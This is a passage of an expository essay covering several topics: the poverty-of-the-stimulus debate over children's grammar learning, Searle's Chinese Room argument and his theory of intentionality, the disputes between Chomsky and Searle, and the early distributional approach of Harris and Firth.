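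The counts depend on what people include. Brian MacWhinney searched about three million utterances to children and found only one yes/no question of the classic form, with a relative clause in the subject. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) counts more broadly and puts the share of deciding sentences at 0.22%. Even at a rate of 0.05%, a child who hears two million sentences by the age of three would hear 1,000 deciding ones. Direct evidence is scarce, but nobody knows how much of it a child needs, and Legate and Yang's comparison is only a rough guide.

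### Counting pairs of words

Others argued that children may not need to hear the deciding sentences. In 2005 Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen built a model that counted pairs of neighbouring words in about ten thousand sentences of speech to young children. They gave it 100 pairs of strings such as "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" The model gave the grammatical string the higher probability in 96 of them, even though it did not represent phrases.

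In 2008 Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues found that the model relied on the pair "who is", which is common in speech to children because of questions like "Who is that?" In those questions "who" is a question word and does not begin a relative clause. The ungrammatical string contains the rare pair "who crying" instead. The model got 87% of their own test sentences right. They then gave "who" and "that" a different label wherever these words began a relative clause, so that other uses of the words could no longer help. The score fell to 20%, with 42% of the sentence pairs undecided.

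Berwick and colleagues reproduced these figures and showed that the same thing happens with three-word sequences, where the score on Reali and Christiansen's sentences fell from 95% to 74%. Reali and Christiansen had also trained a small neural network, which predicted a verb after "the boy who" far more strongly than an adjective. Berwick and colleagues suspect that it also relied on word pairs, since verbs follow pronouns about ten times as often as adjectives do in that corpus.

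The relabelling is a harsh test, because children do hear the same "who" in both places. Kam and colleagues allowed that the coincidence might help a learner get started. Still, a score that depends on the coincidence is poor evidence that the model has found the rule. The frequency of "who is" also could not tell anyone what "Can eagles that fly eat?" means.

### A learner that weighs grammars

Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier made the most serious attempt in 2011. They asked which grammar an ideal learner would choose after reading transcripts of speech to children. Their learner follows Bayes' rule:

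P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G),

where G is a grammar and D is the data. P(G) is higher for shorter grammars. P(D | G) is higher for a grammar that predicts the sentences in the data and wastes little probability on others.

Some invented numbers show how this works, with lengths measured in bits and a lower total meaning a more probable grammar. For a small sample, a memorised list of sentence types might take 100 bits to write down and 400 more to encode the sample, while a grammar with phrases takes 300 and 450. The list is more probable, with a total of 500 against 750. If the sample is ten times as large, the list takes 1,000 bits and the data 4,000, while the phrase grammar still takes 300 and the data 4,500. The phrase grammar is now more probable, with a total of 4,800 against 5,000, because the list has to grow with the sample.

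Perfors and colleagues compared memorised lists, grammars that build sentences word by word, and grammars with phrases inside phrases. Their learner chose the grammars with phrases inside phrases. These grammars could also analyse questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?", although there were none in the training data. The evidence was indirect, and came from other sentences showing that noun phrases with relative clauses occur in the same places as simpler noun phrases. The learner's main built-in preference was for short grammars, which would be useful for learning almost anything.

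Berwick and colleagues replied that a child could use phrases to describe sentences without using them in rules. For example, a child could know that "the man who is tall" is a phrase and still form questions by moving the first "is". Perfors and colleagues never let rules that use phrases compete with rules that don't, so their result does not show which kind a learner would choose. Their grammars also don't explain why speakers can't give a question one of its conceivable meanings.

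The reply is logically sound, but it assumes that speakers form questions by moving words, which Perfors and colleagues doubted. Suppose instead that a yes/no question is a pattern made of an auxiliary, a subject and the rest of the predicate, in that order. "Is", "the man who is tall" and "happy" fit the pattern, and a child never has to choose which "is" to move. The meaning might follow too, since "can" in the eagle question would go with "eat" and the relative clause would be complete without it. Perfors and colleagues did not test whether their learner could work out such meanings. They did show that the lack of direct evidence in step 2 does not mean that children have no evidence.

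### From a preference to an innate grammar

Since many grammars fit any finite sample of sentences, every learner needs some preference among them. Not every preference can be learned, because learning the first one would already require a preference. So step 5 holds, and some of what the learner brings must be innate. Pullum and Scholz agree, calling it a platitude that humans are predisposed to learn language in a way that frogs and spiders are not.

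The dispute is about whether the innate preference is specific to language. The philosophers Ramsey and Stich distinguish three levels of nativism, and evidence for a weak one need not support a strong one. Pearl (2021) treats "poverty of the stimulus" as a claim about the data available to children, which leaves open what is innate. Others combine that claim with a conclusion about innateness. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, describe it as the argument that experience underdetermines our knowledge and "hence" that biology is responsible for much of it. Yang and colleagues set out the argument in numbered steps, which makes the gap in the reasoning easy to see. In one step they write that it is "not obvious" how a general-purpose learner could find the right rule, and in the next they conclude that children must have biases specific to language.

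Defenders of the step offer two kinds of support. First, the same limits appear in unrelated languages. Berwick and colleagues cite German and Irish, where a different kind of word moves but a similar restriction holds. Second, animals have innate special-purpose knowledge. In one experiment, bees that had foraged only on a few late afternoons had to find food on an overcast morning. They danced as though they knew the morning sun was on the opposite side of the sky, where they had never seen it. This shows that innate special-purpose knowledge exists, but not that it includes grammar.

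This step works by eliminating rival explanations, so it depends on a complete list of them, and nobody can be sure the list is complete. The rivals include a preference for short descriptions, limits on memory, and Pinker's suggestion about what listeners already know. A single learner that found the right rules from as much speech as a child hears, without a bias specific to language, would refute the step, which is why people now run the test on neural networks. Such a learner would not prove that children learn in the same way.

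*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* asks what such a learner's biases would be, if not some form of universal grammar. If the term covers any bias at all, universal grammar certainly exists, but the term no longer expresses Chomsky's claim that children are born knowing something about language in particular.

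## Searle's Chinese Room and his account of intentionality

Searle's argument starts with a program that already works, after any learning is done. In 1980, Searle took supporters of strong AI to hold that programs like Schank's understood stories and also explained how people understand them. He tested such a theory by imagining that his own mind worked as the theory describes.

### The man in the room

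Searle knows no Chinese and doubts that he could tell written Chinese from written Japanese. He imagines being locked in a room while people outside give him three batches of Chinese writing. The second batch comes with rules, in English, for matching its symbols to those of the first. The third comes with more rules, for matching its symbols to the other two batches and choosing which symbols to hand back. He can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. The people outside have names for the batches, the rules and the symbols he returns, but he doesn't know them.

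| What the man has | What the people outside call it | Its counterpart in Schank's work |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of Chinese | The script | General knowledge about restaurants |
| Second batch | The story | A customer is pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip |
| Third batch | The questions | "Did the man eat the hamburger?" |
| Symbols he hands back | The answers | "Yes, he ate the hamburger" |
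| Rules in English | The program | The software |

After a while the man follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside the room can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers just as well because he understands them. He knows that the English story is about a hamburger, but he doesn't know what the Chinese story is about, only which symbols go together.

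The man in Searle's room answers the same kind of question equally well in English and Chinese but understands only English. Searle concluded that good answers do not prove understanding. He therefore rejected the Turing test, the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal that people should count a machine as intelligent if they cannot tell its conversation from a person's.

Searle also used the comparison against the claim that the program explains human understanding. Supporters of strong AI could say that the man does more of the same symbol manipulation when he reads English. Searle admitted that he had not shown this to be false. But the man follows the whole program for Chinese without understanding any Chinese, so Searle saw no reason to think that a program contributes anything to his understanding of English.

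Searle agreed with his critics that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English stories fully, French ones less well, German ones less well still, and Chinese ones not at all. His argument needs only clear cases of full understanding and of none. He considered it a metaphor to say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and thought the metaphor comes easily because tools serve human purposes. He wrote that a computer has zero understanding of a story, unlike his partial understanding of German.

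The idea of a person carrying out a program is older than Searle's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess program that Turing wrote in the 1940s for a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions and need not know that the symbols are chess moves. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

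### The argument in steps

The 1980 paper tells the story without a numbered proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia reconstructs the argument as follows. If strong AI is true, some program gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. So strong AI is false. The argument is valid, and critics mostly question whether the man is what would understand Chinese if strong AI were true.

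Searle later wanted a more general result. He gave it in *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, and again for the readers of *Scientific American*, as Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*. In this report's terms, it goes:

1. Programs are formal. A program consists of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape.
2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
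3. Formal symbol manipulation is not by itself sufficient for contents.
4. So running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

Hardly anyone disputes that programs are formal. The rules of Turing's theoretical computer are instructions such as "print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1", and they work the same way whatever the 0s and 1s stand for, so one program can run on many kinds of hardware. Searle thought it equally obvious that minds have contents, since someone who thinks about Kansas City or wishes for a cold beer is thinking about something. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the premise that formal symbol manipulation is not sufficient for mental contents.

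Searle supported this premise in two ways that don't fit together well. In *Scientific American*, he first presented it as what the Chinese Room had demonstrated, but later in the same article he said he had not spent much time arguing for it because it was a logical truth. It is certainly a logical truth that a shape is not a meaning, but supporters of strong AI can accept that. They hold that enough symbol manipulation of the right kind would amount to understanding, which does not look like a contradiction. If the premise rests on the Chinese Room instead, it is only as secure as the judgment that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese.

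Searle did try to show that denying the premise leads to problems. In his example, the man gets bored and decides to interpret the Chinese symbols as moves in a game of chess, while a woman looking through the window decides that they are predictions about the stock market. Searle concluded that the symbols allow any number of interpretations and have no meaning of their own.

This is persuasive for a handful of symbols, but less so for years of fluent conversation. Someone could always write a code book that turned each Chinese sentence into a stock-market prediction. But unless the predictions also made sense together and followed from one another as the sentences do, most of the meaning would come from the code book. The pattern of use rules out many interpretations, even if it doesn't single out one. The chess example does not settle whether it rules out enough of them to give the words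 a meaning.

### What Searle did not claim

Searle did not believe a thinking machine had to be built like a human being. In *Can Computers Think?* he supposes that Martians arrive on Earth, that people conclude they have minds, and that their heads turn out to contain only green slime. In that case, he says, green slime can cause minds. He thought it an open question whether people could build a thinking machine out of silicon or anything else.

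Searle held that a machine with intentionality must match the brain's causal powers, but he did not require it to have neurons. He compared the requirement to saying that a diesel engine must be as powerful as a petrol engine to drive a car at the same speed. This is true but not very informative. Searle never identified the powers in question, so his requirement does not provide a way to tell whether a given machine meets it.

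He also did not claim that computers can't think. Anything can count as a computer under some description, he wrote in 1984, including the pen on his desk, which runs the program "Stay there". Brains are computers in this trivial sense, and they think. His own computers gave off heat and a humming noise, and in *Scientific American* he said that no law of logic prevents a computer from giving off consciousness too. He considered the idea scientifically out of the question. But if it happened, the hardware would be responsible, not the program, so it would not support strong AI.

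That concession matters for chatbots because, even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that running the program is not enough for understanding. The machine running it could still understand something if it has something else that the man in the room lacks. Searle concluded that the computer understands nothing by adding the premise that it has nothing relevant that the man doesn't have. This premise is plausible, but it is a judgment about hardware that the thought experiment does not establish.

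Searle also distinguished simulation from duplication. A computer can simulate a fire without burning anything, and a program that models the stomach can't digest a pizza. He asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He suspected that people who expected this mistakenly judged minds only by behaviour and thought of the mind as separate from the biology of the brain.

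When Searle compares simulated understanding to a simulated fire, he assumes part of what he needs to show, because a simulation sometimes has the property it simulates. A program that simulates someone adding up a bill produces a real total. Searle would answer that a desk calculator also gets correct totals without understanding numbers. The question is then whether understanding is more like a fire or more like a sum, and examples of either kind can't settle that.

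### Intentionality, original and derived

On Searle's account, the man lacks intentionality in Chinese. Some mental states, such as a general feeling of anxiety, lack it because they aren't about anything in particular.

The University of Western Ontario's *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a course summary of Searle's theory, explains that an intentional state has a content and a psychological mode. Believing, hoping and fearing that it will rain have the same content but different modes. The content usually sets conditions of satisfaction, which must hold for the state to be satisfied. In an example from Searle, Robert believes that Ronald Reagan is President. The belief is about Reagan, and its condition of satisfaction is that Reagan is President.

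Beliefs and desires have to fit the world in opposite directions. If Robert believes that it is raining and it isn't, the belief is wrong and he should change it. If he wants it to rain and it doesn't, the desire is merely unfulfilled, and the world would have to change to satisfy it.

Searle used this account to explain why a mental state can't be a pattern of shapes. An English speaker and a Chinese speaker can both believe that it is raining, though they would write the belief down in different symbols. The belief itself has no shape, and it is the belief that it is raining because rain would make it true.

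Written sentences consist of shapes, yet they can also be true or false. According to Searle, their intentionality is derived, whereas that of mental states is original. The marks "It is raining" are about the weather because people use them to express beliefs about the weather. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view that the meaning of language rests on the more basic, biological intentionality of the mind. A bus timetable is about buses in the derived way, though nobody thinks it knows anything about them. Searle held that the output of computers also has only derived intentionality.

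In Searle's theory, a belief has conditions of satisfaction only as part of a large network of other intentional states, so meaning is not a simple link between one symbol and one object. Someone could hardly believe that Reagan is President without having beliefs about countries or governments. Intentional states also depend on a background of skills. So handing the man in the room a hamburger with a Chinese label would not by itself give him everything a Chinese speaker knows.

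The distinction between original and derived intentionality is useful, but it doesn't show which of the two a computer has. A supporter of strong AI can agree that timetables borrow their meaning from people and still hold that the right program would have original intentionality, as people do. Searle's theory explains his verdict on the Chinese Room, but he needs the thought experiment, or some other argument, to rule out original intentionality in a program.

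### Understanding and consciousness

Searle later gave a reason for tying understanding to consciousness. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), he argued for what he called the Connection Principle, which says that an unconscious state can be intentional only if it could in principle become conscious. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France, because she could bring the belief to mind if she woke up. The chemical changes in her neurons are not unconscious thoughts, since she could never become aware of them as thoughts.

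Searle argued that an intentional state always presents its object in a particular way. Someone can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, perhaps because she has never heard of hydrogen. He held that we can understand what it is for a state to present things in one way and not another only in terms of how it would appear in consciousness.

Searle's connection principle would help him against critics who say that the man in the room understands Chinese without knowing it. Under the principle, if the man could never become aware of this understanding, it would not count as understanding. But the principle is more controversial than the argument it would protect. González Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the classificatory scheme of reality*, argued that Searle had no coherent account of unconscious mental states. Anyone who rejects the principle can hold, as the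 Stanford Encyclopedia notes, that a program might produce understanding without consciousness. If the principle is true, a chatbot that understands a sentence must also be capable of consciousness, which is much harder to find out than whether it answers well.

### Is computation in the eye of the beholder?

In January 1990 Searle wrote in *Scientific American* that brains are trivially computers. On 30 March he gave a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in Los Angeles, published as *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, and said that the title question had no clear sense. He had a new argument, which he said he should have seen ten years earlier.

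The Chinese Room argument assumes that the computer manipulates symbols. Searle now asked what makes something a symbol. Engineers can let 4 volts stand for 0 and 7 volts for 1, but nothing about the voltages requires this. The philosopher Ned Block had described a logic gate, the basic switch of a computer, built from cats, mice and cheese. Searle pointed out that nobody could make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, whereas a computer needs only parts that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s.

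Searle concluded that computation, unlike mass, is not a physical feature of things but something people assign to them. An object found in nature may be shaped like a chair, but it doesn't function as a chair until somebody uses it as one. Similarly, a shop-bought computer computes because it has users. The brain has no user inside it reading the symbols, so scientists could not discover that it is a computer. The reviewer of Searle's 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* in The New York Review of Books argued that if a program exists only where some mind interprets a physical process as one, using programs to explain what a mind is would be circular.

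Searle's most famous example was the wall behind him. He argued that it contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. On the standard definition of computation, he said, the wall is therefore running WordStar.

The wall example is the weakest part of Searle's case, as he partly conceded. If someone presses a different key, a computer running WordStar puts a different letter on the screen, but no corresponding change occurs in the wall. This difference in how the two objects work doesn't depend on an observer. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation, one that required the right causal relations between a program's states, could probably exclude the wall. He maintained that calling those states 0s and 1s would still be an interpretation. He was right about the labels, but a defender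 of computational psychology can say that what matters is the causal pattern. Searle replied that a pattern isn't a computation until somebody treats it as one, which is close to the point in dispute.

Endicott calls Searle's new position an "unabashed anti-realism" that differs significantly from his earlier work. Preston observes that Searle concedes less to the computational view of the mind here than he did in the Chinese Room. The two arguments are separate, so someone who thinks that a laptop really does compute can still accept the Chinese Room.

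### Running a neural network by hand

Language models are a good test of Searle's remark that "nothing that follows depends upon the details of Schank's programs", because they have little in common with those programs. To put a language model in the room, the programmers would replace the rule book with a table of weights and instructions for doing arithmetic.

A toy network with three shapes in its vocabulary shows what the man would do. The numbers are invented.

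| Shape | Numbers to use when it comes in | Weights for scoring it as the next shape |
|---|---|---|
| Squiggle | 2, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Squoggle | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Loop | 0, 2 | 1, 2 |

Somebody passes in a squiggle, so the man copies down 2 and −1. To score each shape that could come next, he multiplies these numbers by that shape's weights and adds the results. Squiggle gets 0 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = −1. Squoggle gets 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, and loop gets 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Squoggle has the highest score, so he hands one back. If the instructions call for some variety, he can turn the scores into probabilities and roll dice to choose.

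A real language model works on much longer lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of such sums, and combines the lists for all the earlier words, but the steps are still arithmetic. For each weight, the man does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition to a running total.

If the model has 70 billion weights, processing one word piece takes about 140 billion operations. At one operation a second, without sleep, the man needs over 4,400 years for each one. If the question is 20 word pieces long and the answer 10, he has to go through the whole table 29 times, even if he keeps his notes and never repeats a sum. The answer would take him nearly 130,000 years, and he would still not know what the question was about.

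Searle's argument has the same form as before. The man's sums are formal steps that produce the same answers as the computer's. If following the program doesn't make him understand, then following it is not enough to make anything understand. Searle said in 1984 that the size and speed of a program were irrelevant. He answered the Churchlands by imagining the gymnasium and by pointing out that one person can do a network's parallel operations one after another and get the same result.

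Schank's team wrote down what they knew about restaurants, so the people outside the room could explain to the man inside what each part of the script stood for. Engineers can't explain a language model's weights in that way, because nobody chose any of them to stand for a hamburger. The programmers therefore contribute much less of the meaning, and the people who wrote the training text contribute most of it. Searle could accept this and still hold that the meaning is borrowed.

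The other change is that the story becomes less convincing. Schank's program answered a few kinds of question about restaurants, and most people would agree that it understood nothing even if they had never heard of the Chinese Room. With a large network, the argument depends much more on what the man can tell from the inside. He spends thousands of years multiplying numbers for each word piece and sees only a few of them at a time. He certainly doesn't understand Chinese, but it is less clear that he could notice understanding if the process as a whole produced any.

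## Where Chomsky and Searle disagree with each other

Searle wrote about Chomsky before he wrote about computers, in a mostly admiring 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books. He ranked Chomsky's work with that of Keynes and Freud, and he took Chomsky's side against the behaviourists. He argued that behaviourists cannot explain how children acquire a grammar using stimulus and response alone, and that if they add innate mechanisms rich enough to explain it, stimulus and response are no longer interesting.

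Searle was much less happy with Chomsky's picture of language as a whole. He thought that language exists for communication as the heart exists to pump blood, and that it was "pointless and perverse" to study the structure without the function. For example, "I like her cooking" can mean that the speaker likes the food she makes, the way she makes it, or even that somebody is cooking her. Chomsky explained the ambiguity by deriving the same string of words from several underlying structures. Searle accepted this but thought it left out why a language would let one string stand for several structures. Doing so saves speakers effort, and listeners can usually tell from the context which meaning is intended.

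Chomsky did not think the needs of communication had shaped grammar in any important way. He had written that meaning "need not involve communication or even the attempt to communicate". He later moved further from Searle. A review of his late book *What Kind of Creatures Are We?* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a theory in which grammar is tied much more closely to thought than to speech.

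### Piles of stones

Searle's best criticism in the 1972 essay was about meaning. Chomsky's colleagues had added a component to his grammar that was supposed to assign "readings" to sentences. "I went to the bank" would get two readings, a nonsensical sentence would get none, and two sentences with the same meaning would get the same reading.

Searle asked what a reading was. If it is a paraphrase in English, the theory is circular, because only someone who already understands English can use it. If it is just a formal object, then anything in the right numbers and arrangements will do, and Searle's example was piles of stones. The theory could assign two piles to the sentence about the bank and none to nonsense, and it would meet all its formal requirements without explaining anything about meaning. Chomsky's school expected to write the real readings in an undiscovered universal alphabet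 of meanings. Searle replied that such an alphabet would be either another language that somebody had to understand or another list of formal objects.

This argument is very close to the Chinese Room, which came eight years later. People who cite Chomsky and Searle together against language models tend to miss that Searle first used this line of thought against Chomsky's own theory.

Searle's alternative came from his work on speech acts. In his view, someone who knows what "The flower is red" means knows that anyone who says it is making a statement and so is committed to the flower's being red. The linguist George Lakoff, in a 1973 letter to The New York Review of Books, agreed that nobody can study the form of language apart from its use. He also attacked the inference from universal features of language to an innate faculty for language alone, which Searle had largely let stand. Chomsky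 found it hard to imagine a general theory of learning that would explain those features, and Lakoff answered that "nothing follows from a lack of imagination".

### Rules that nobody knows they follow

In 1980 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Chomsky's article "Rules and Representations" with a commentary by Searle, in the same volume as Searle's Chinese Room paper. Searle objected that a rule can describe what people do even if they are not following it. An equation describes the path of a falling stone, but the stone does not follow the equation, whereas British drivers keep to the left because they know the rule. Chomsky claimed that grammatical rules guide speakers and do not merely describe what they do. Searle wanted more evidence for this than the rules' success in predicting which sentences people accept.

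Chomsky argued that if crediting speakers with certain rules explains their speech and judgments better than any rival theory, that is a reason to believe they have those rules, just as it would be in physics. He saw no need for a special sort of evidence. For readers who objected to saying that speakers "know" these rules, he offered the technical term "cognize".

A commentary on Searle's 1990 article about the unconscious gives a good example of such a rule. In many accents of English, "finger" has a hard "g" in the middle and "singer" does not. Roughly, a word made from a verb ending in "-ng" has no hard "g". Few speakers could state this rule, but when people are told that "to bling" means to look under tables and are asked what to call a person who does it, they say "blinger" without the hard "g". They can't have memorised the pronunciation of a word they have never heard.

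By 1990 Searle had a more radical objection, based on his connection principle, which holds that a state that could never become conscious isn't about anything. Chomsky had written that universal grammar may be entirely inaccessible to introspection. If so, Searle concluded, nobody follows it unconsciously either. He compared it to a reflex. When people turn their heads, their eyes turn the other way by about the same amount, which keeps the image steady. A scientist could write this down as a rule, but a circuit in the brain stem moves the eyes, and animals have that circuit because it helps them see. Searle wanted to explain language in the same way, by a mechanism in the brain and the useful pattern it produces.

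Searle therefore did not deny that children are born with something that limits which languages they can learn, but he denied that it consists of rules they unconsciously know. This disagreement has limited bearing on Chomsky's argument about children, because a child would ask the same questions whether a brain structure or an unconscious rule stopped them from moving the first "is" to the front. Crain and Nakayama's experiment with the Jabba doll could not have distinguished between the two explanations.

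The connection principle has serious problems of its own. Searle allowed that someone might want water but be unable to become aware of it because of a blockage in the brain. He still counted this as a desire because the same brain state is a conscious desire in other people. The commentator with the "blinger" example asked readers to imagine people who are conscious of applying the "-ng" rule, and whose brains are in the same state as an ordinary speaker's when they apply it. By Searle's reasoning, ordinary speakers have the rule too, and a blockage keeps them from becoming aware of it. Anyone could tell this story about any rule a linguist proposes, so the principle would no longer exclude anything.

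Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, argue that Searle has no version of the principle that is both plausible and in conflict with linguistics. The principle might require only that someone could consciously think the same thought, in which case linguists satisfy it whenever they think about the rules they attribute to children. Or it might require that the very same mental event could have been conscious. They doubt this, because becoming conscious can change what a mental event does so much that it is no longer the same event. Similarly, if Paul Revere had only whispered "The British are coming," the whisper would probably have been a different event from the shout, despite carrying the same message. They admit that this objection is technical, but they see no way to state the principle that avoids it.

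Chomsky (1990) also wrote a commentary, *Accessibility “in principle”*. Searle replied that Chomsky took him to be giving people special authority about their own minds, as if they had an inner eye. He denied this, and said that their earlier dispute had been about evidence while the new one was about what mental states are.

I think Searle's older complaint holds up better than the principle. He wrote in 1972 that nobody had clearly explained in what sense speakers "know" the rules of their grammar, and calling it "cognizing," as Chomsky does, doesn't explain it.

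### Did Chomsky abandon the rules?

In February 2002 Searle reviewed Chomsky's *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* under the title "End of the Revolution" and said that Chomsky had given up the original project. Sylvain Bromberger, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, denied this in a letter to The New York Review of Books. According to Bromberger, the revolution rested on three conjectures, all of which Chomsky still held: that a sequence of hierarchical structures can represent each sentence, that universal conditions govern the step from each structure to the next, and that those conditions come from the innate make-up of the human mind.

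Searle replied that Chomsky's early theory had promised something more definite, a set of rules for each language that would generate all its sentences and nothing else. He quoted Chomsky's later statement that there are no rules for forming relative clauses in Hindi or passives in Japanese.

They were mostly arguing about different things. Chomsky dropped rules for particular constructions, such as yes/no questions, in favour of merge and some general principles. But Bromberger's three conjectures survive that change, and Searle agreed that Chomsky's core conception of the subject had not changed. Searle's philosophical objection still applies, because children are no more aware of the general principles than of the old rules.

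### Is it a fact that machines do or don't think?

Searle held that whether someone understands Chinese is a matter of fact, and that the man in his Chinese room doesn't. Chomsky thought the question of whether machines think was largely about the choice of words. He often cited Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, in which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains, Turing called the question "too meaningless" to deserve discussion and asked instead whether a computer could pass his test.

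In *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind*, Chomsky compares asking whether a computer plays chess or translates Chinese to asking whether aeroplanes fly. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim. This is a convention of English rather than a discovery about the machines, and speakers of another language might use the words differently. Chomsky calls these questions of decision, not of fact. If he is right, Searle and the people who insist that chatbots understand are both wrong to treat the question as factual.

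Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine*, a blog post, objects that "swim" has a reasonably clear meaning that involves moving parts of the body. Once people have settled on that meaning, it is a fact that submarines don't swim. Chomsky could accept this, since people still had to choose the meaning. Searle has a stronger reply because he links understanding to consciousness. Whether an animal is in pain doesn't depend on how people use the word "pain". Likewise, if understanding a sentence involves conscious experience, a machine either has that experience or lacks it, whatever people call it.

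*Fair play for machines* (2013), another blog post, accuses Chomsky of deliberately misreading Turing's remark as a dismissal of the whole subject. Turing certainly cared about thinking machines, and the question he substituted has a factual answer. But right after the remark, he made a prediction fairly close to Chomsky's point, that by the end of the century the use of words would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

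Chomsky was not always consistent about this. In a 2023 article attacking ChatGPT, he and two co-authors contrasted the program with "true intelligence", as though there were a fact about which systems have it.

### Words and things

Chomsky can't easily object, as many people do, that language models' words don't refer to anything, because he doubts that anyone's words do. In *New Horizons* he observes that someone can call London so unhappy, ugly and polluted that it should be destroyed and rebuilt a hundred miles away. The people are unhappy, the buildings are ugly and the air is polluted, yet the speaker expects London to survive the loss of its buildings and its location. Chomsky thinks that nothing in the world has all these properties. Similarly, a book that someone is planning may weigh five pounds if he ever writes it, so "book" covers both something in the author's head and a physical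 object.

Chomsky concludes that people use words to refer to things in many ways, but that words themselves have no fixed relation to things that a science of language could study. Linguists treat the syllable "ba" as something in the speaker's mind that guides the mouth and the ear, not as standing for an object in the world. He suggests treating a word's meaning similarly, as something in the mind that guides thought and talk. He makes an exception for scientific terms, which scientists design to pick out real things. In his lecture *Language and the Cognitive Science Revolution(s)*, Chomsky (2011) said that seventeenth-century thinkers had begun to discover important things about meaning that later generations mostly lost.

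The examples are good, but they don't show as much as Chomsky wants. "London" might refer to the people in one part of a sentence and to the buildings in another, or a city might be a complicated thing that can move. Either way, the word would still be related to the world, only in a messier way than philosophers have tended to assume.

In Searle's theory, a speaker's belief really is about London, so a critic who follows him can say that a chatbot's sentences are about things only because of people. Chomsky could say that a chatbot doesn't refer to things as people do, but he would then have to explain why "refer" isn't, like "fly", a word that people may extend to machines if they choose.

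In *Chinese Rooms and Linguistic Knowledge*, the philosopher Colin McGinn combines parts of both views. Like Chomsky, he thinks that how people know what words mean is a mystery. He thinks the Chinese Room shows only that knowing how to put words together isn't knowing what they mean, which leaves open whether a machine could know both. That understates what the argument shows, because the man in the room gives sensible answers to questions, which he couldn't do with the rules of grammar alone. But McGinn is right that without an account of how people know what words mean, nobody can be sure that a machine doesn't know what they mean.

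### Who accepts what

| Question | Chomsky | Searle |
|---|---|---|
| Is grammar innate? | Yes, children are born with some knowledge of it | Something in the brain limits which languages children can learn, but it isn't unconscious knowledge of rules |
| Is the mind a computer? | The language faculty is a computational system | No, except when someone consciously calculates |
| Does meaning require a link to things in the world? | Not for everyday words, though people use them to refer | Yes, through what speakers believe and intend |
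| Is it a matter of fact whether a machine understands? | No, mostly a choice of words | Yes, and running a program isn't enough |

The computer row doesn't mean that Chomsky held what Searle called strong AI. *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)*, a set of course notes on one of Chomsky's papers, lists computational systems among the levels at which scientists can study the brain, along with atoms, cells and neural networks. Studying the brain at that level doesn't imply that anything running the same computation would have a mind.

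Searle objected even to the weaker claim. In a June 2002 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Steven Pinker complained that Searle's philosophy would rule out most of cognitive science. Searle replied that scientists may describe the brain as processing information, but only in the sense that a tree processes information about the seasons when it forms rings. A person working out his income tax, by contrast, is computing whether or not anybody describes him that way.

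A person can accept one of the two arguments and reject the other. Pinker is one of the best-known defenders of an innate capacity for language, but he thinks the Chinese Room is little more than an appeal to common sense. A linguist could also take the opposite position, that a network has learned English grammar but understands nothing.

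## The case for learning language from its statistics

Zellig Harris, who taught Chomsky, thought that linguists could describe a whole language by recording where its parts occur. In *Distributional Structure* (1954), he defined the distribution of a part as the sum of its environments, meaning everything that occurs around it. He claimed that such a description does not need to draw on history or meaning.

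For example, a linguist might ask whether "persist" and "person" each consist of two meaningful parts. Their meanings don't settle the question. Harris divided "persist" because "per" also occurs in "pertain" and "sist" in "consist" and "resist", but he left "person" whole because its parts don't recur in this way. He also described a procedure for finding the boundaries. The linguist takes an utterance and, after each sound, counts the different sounds that come next in other utterances with the same beginning. The count tends to shrink in the middle of a word, where few continuations are possible, and to jump at the end, where almost any new word can begin.

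Harris then turned to meaning. "Eye-doctor" can replace "oculist" in almost any sentence, but "lawyer" cannot replace it in a sentence about having one's eyes examined by the same oculist for twenty years. He concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", which is the core of what people now call the distributional hypothesis. But he said that linguists could not fully define a word's meaning in this way. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the pair "oculist" and "eye-doctor" to him, doubted that anyone could establish even the correlation.

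The slogan for this approach, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth. He wrote it in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis* (Firth, 1957) while discussing the word "ass", which often occurs in remarks like "You silly ass!". He also pointed out that people talk about milking cows but not about milking tigresses, which already separates "cow" and "tigress" in meaning.

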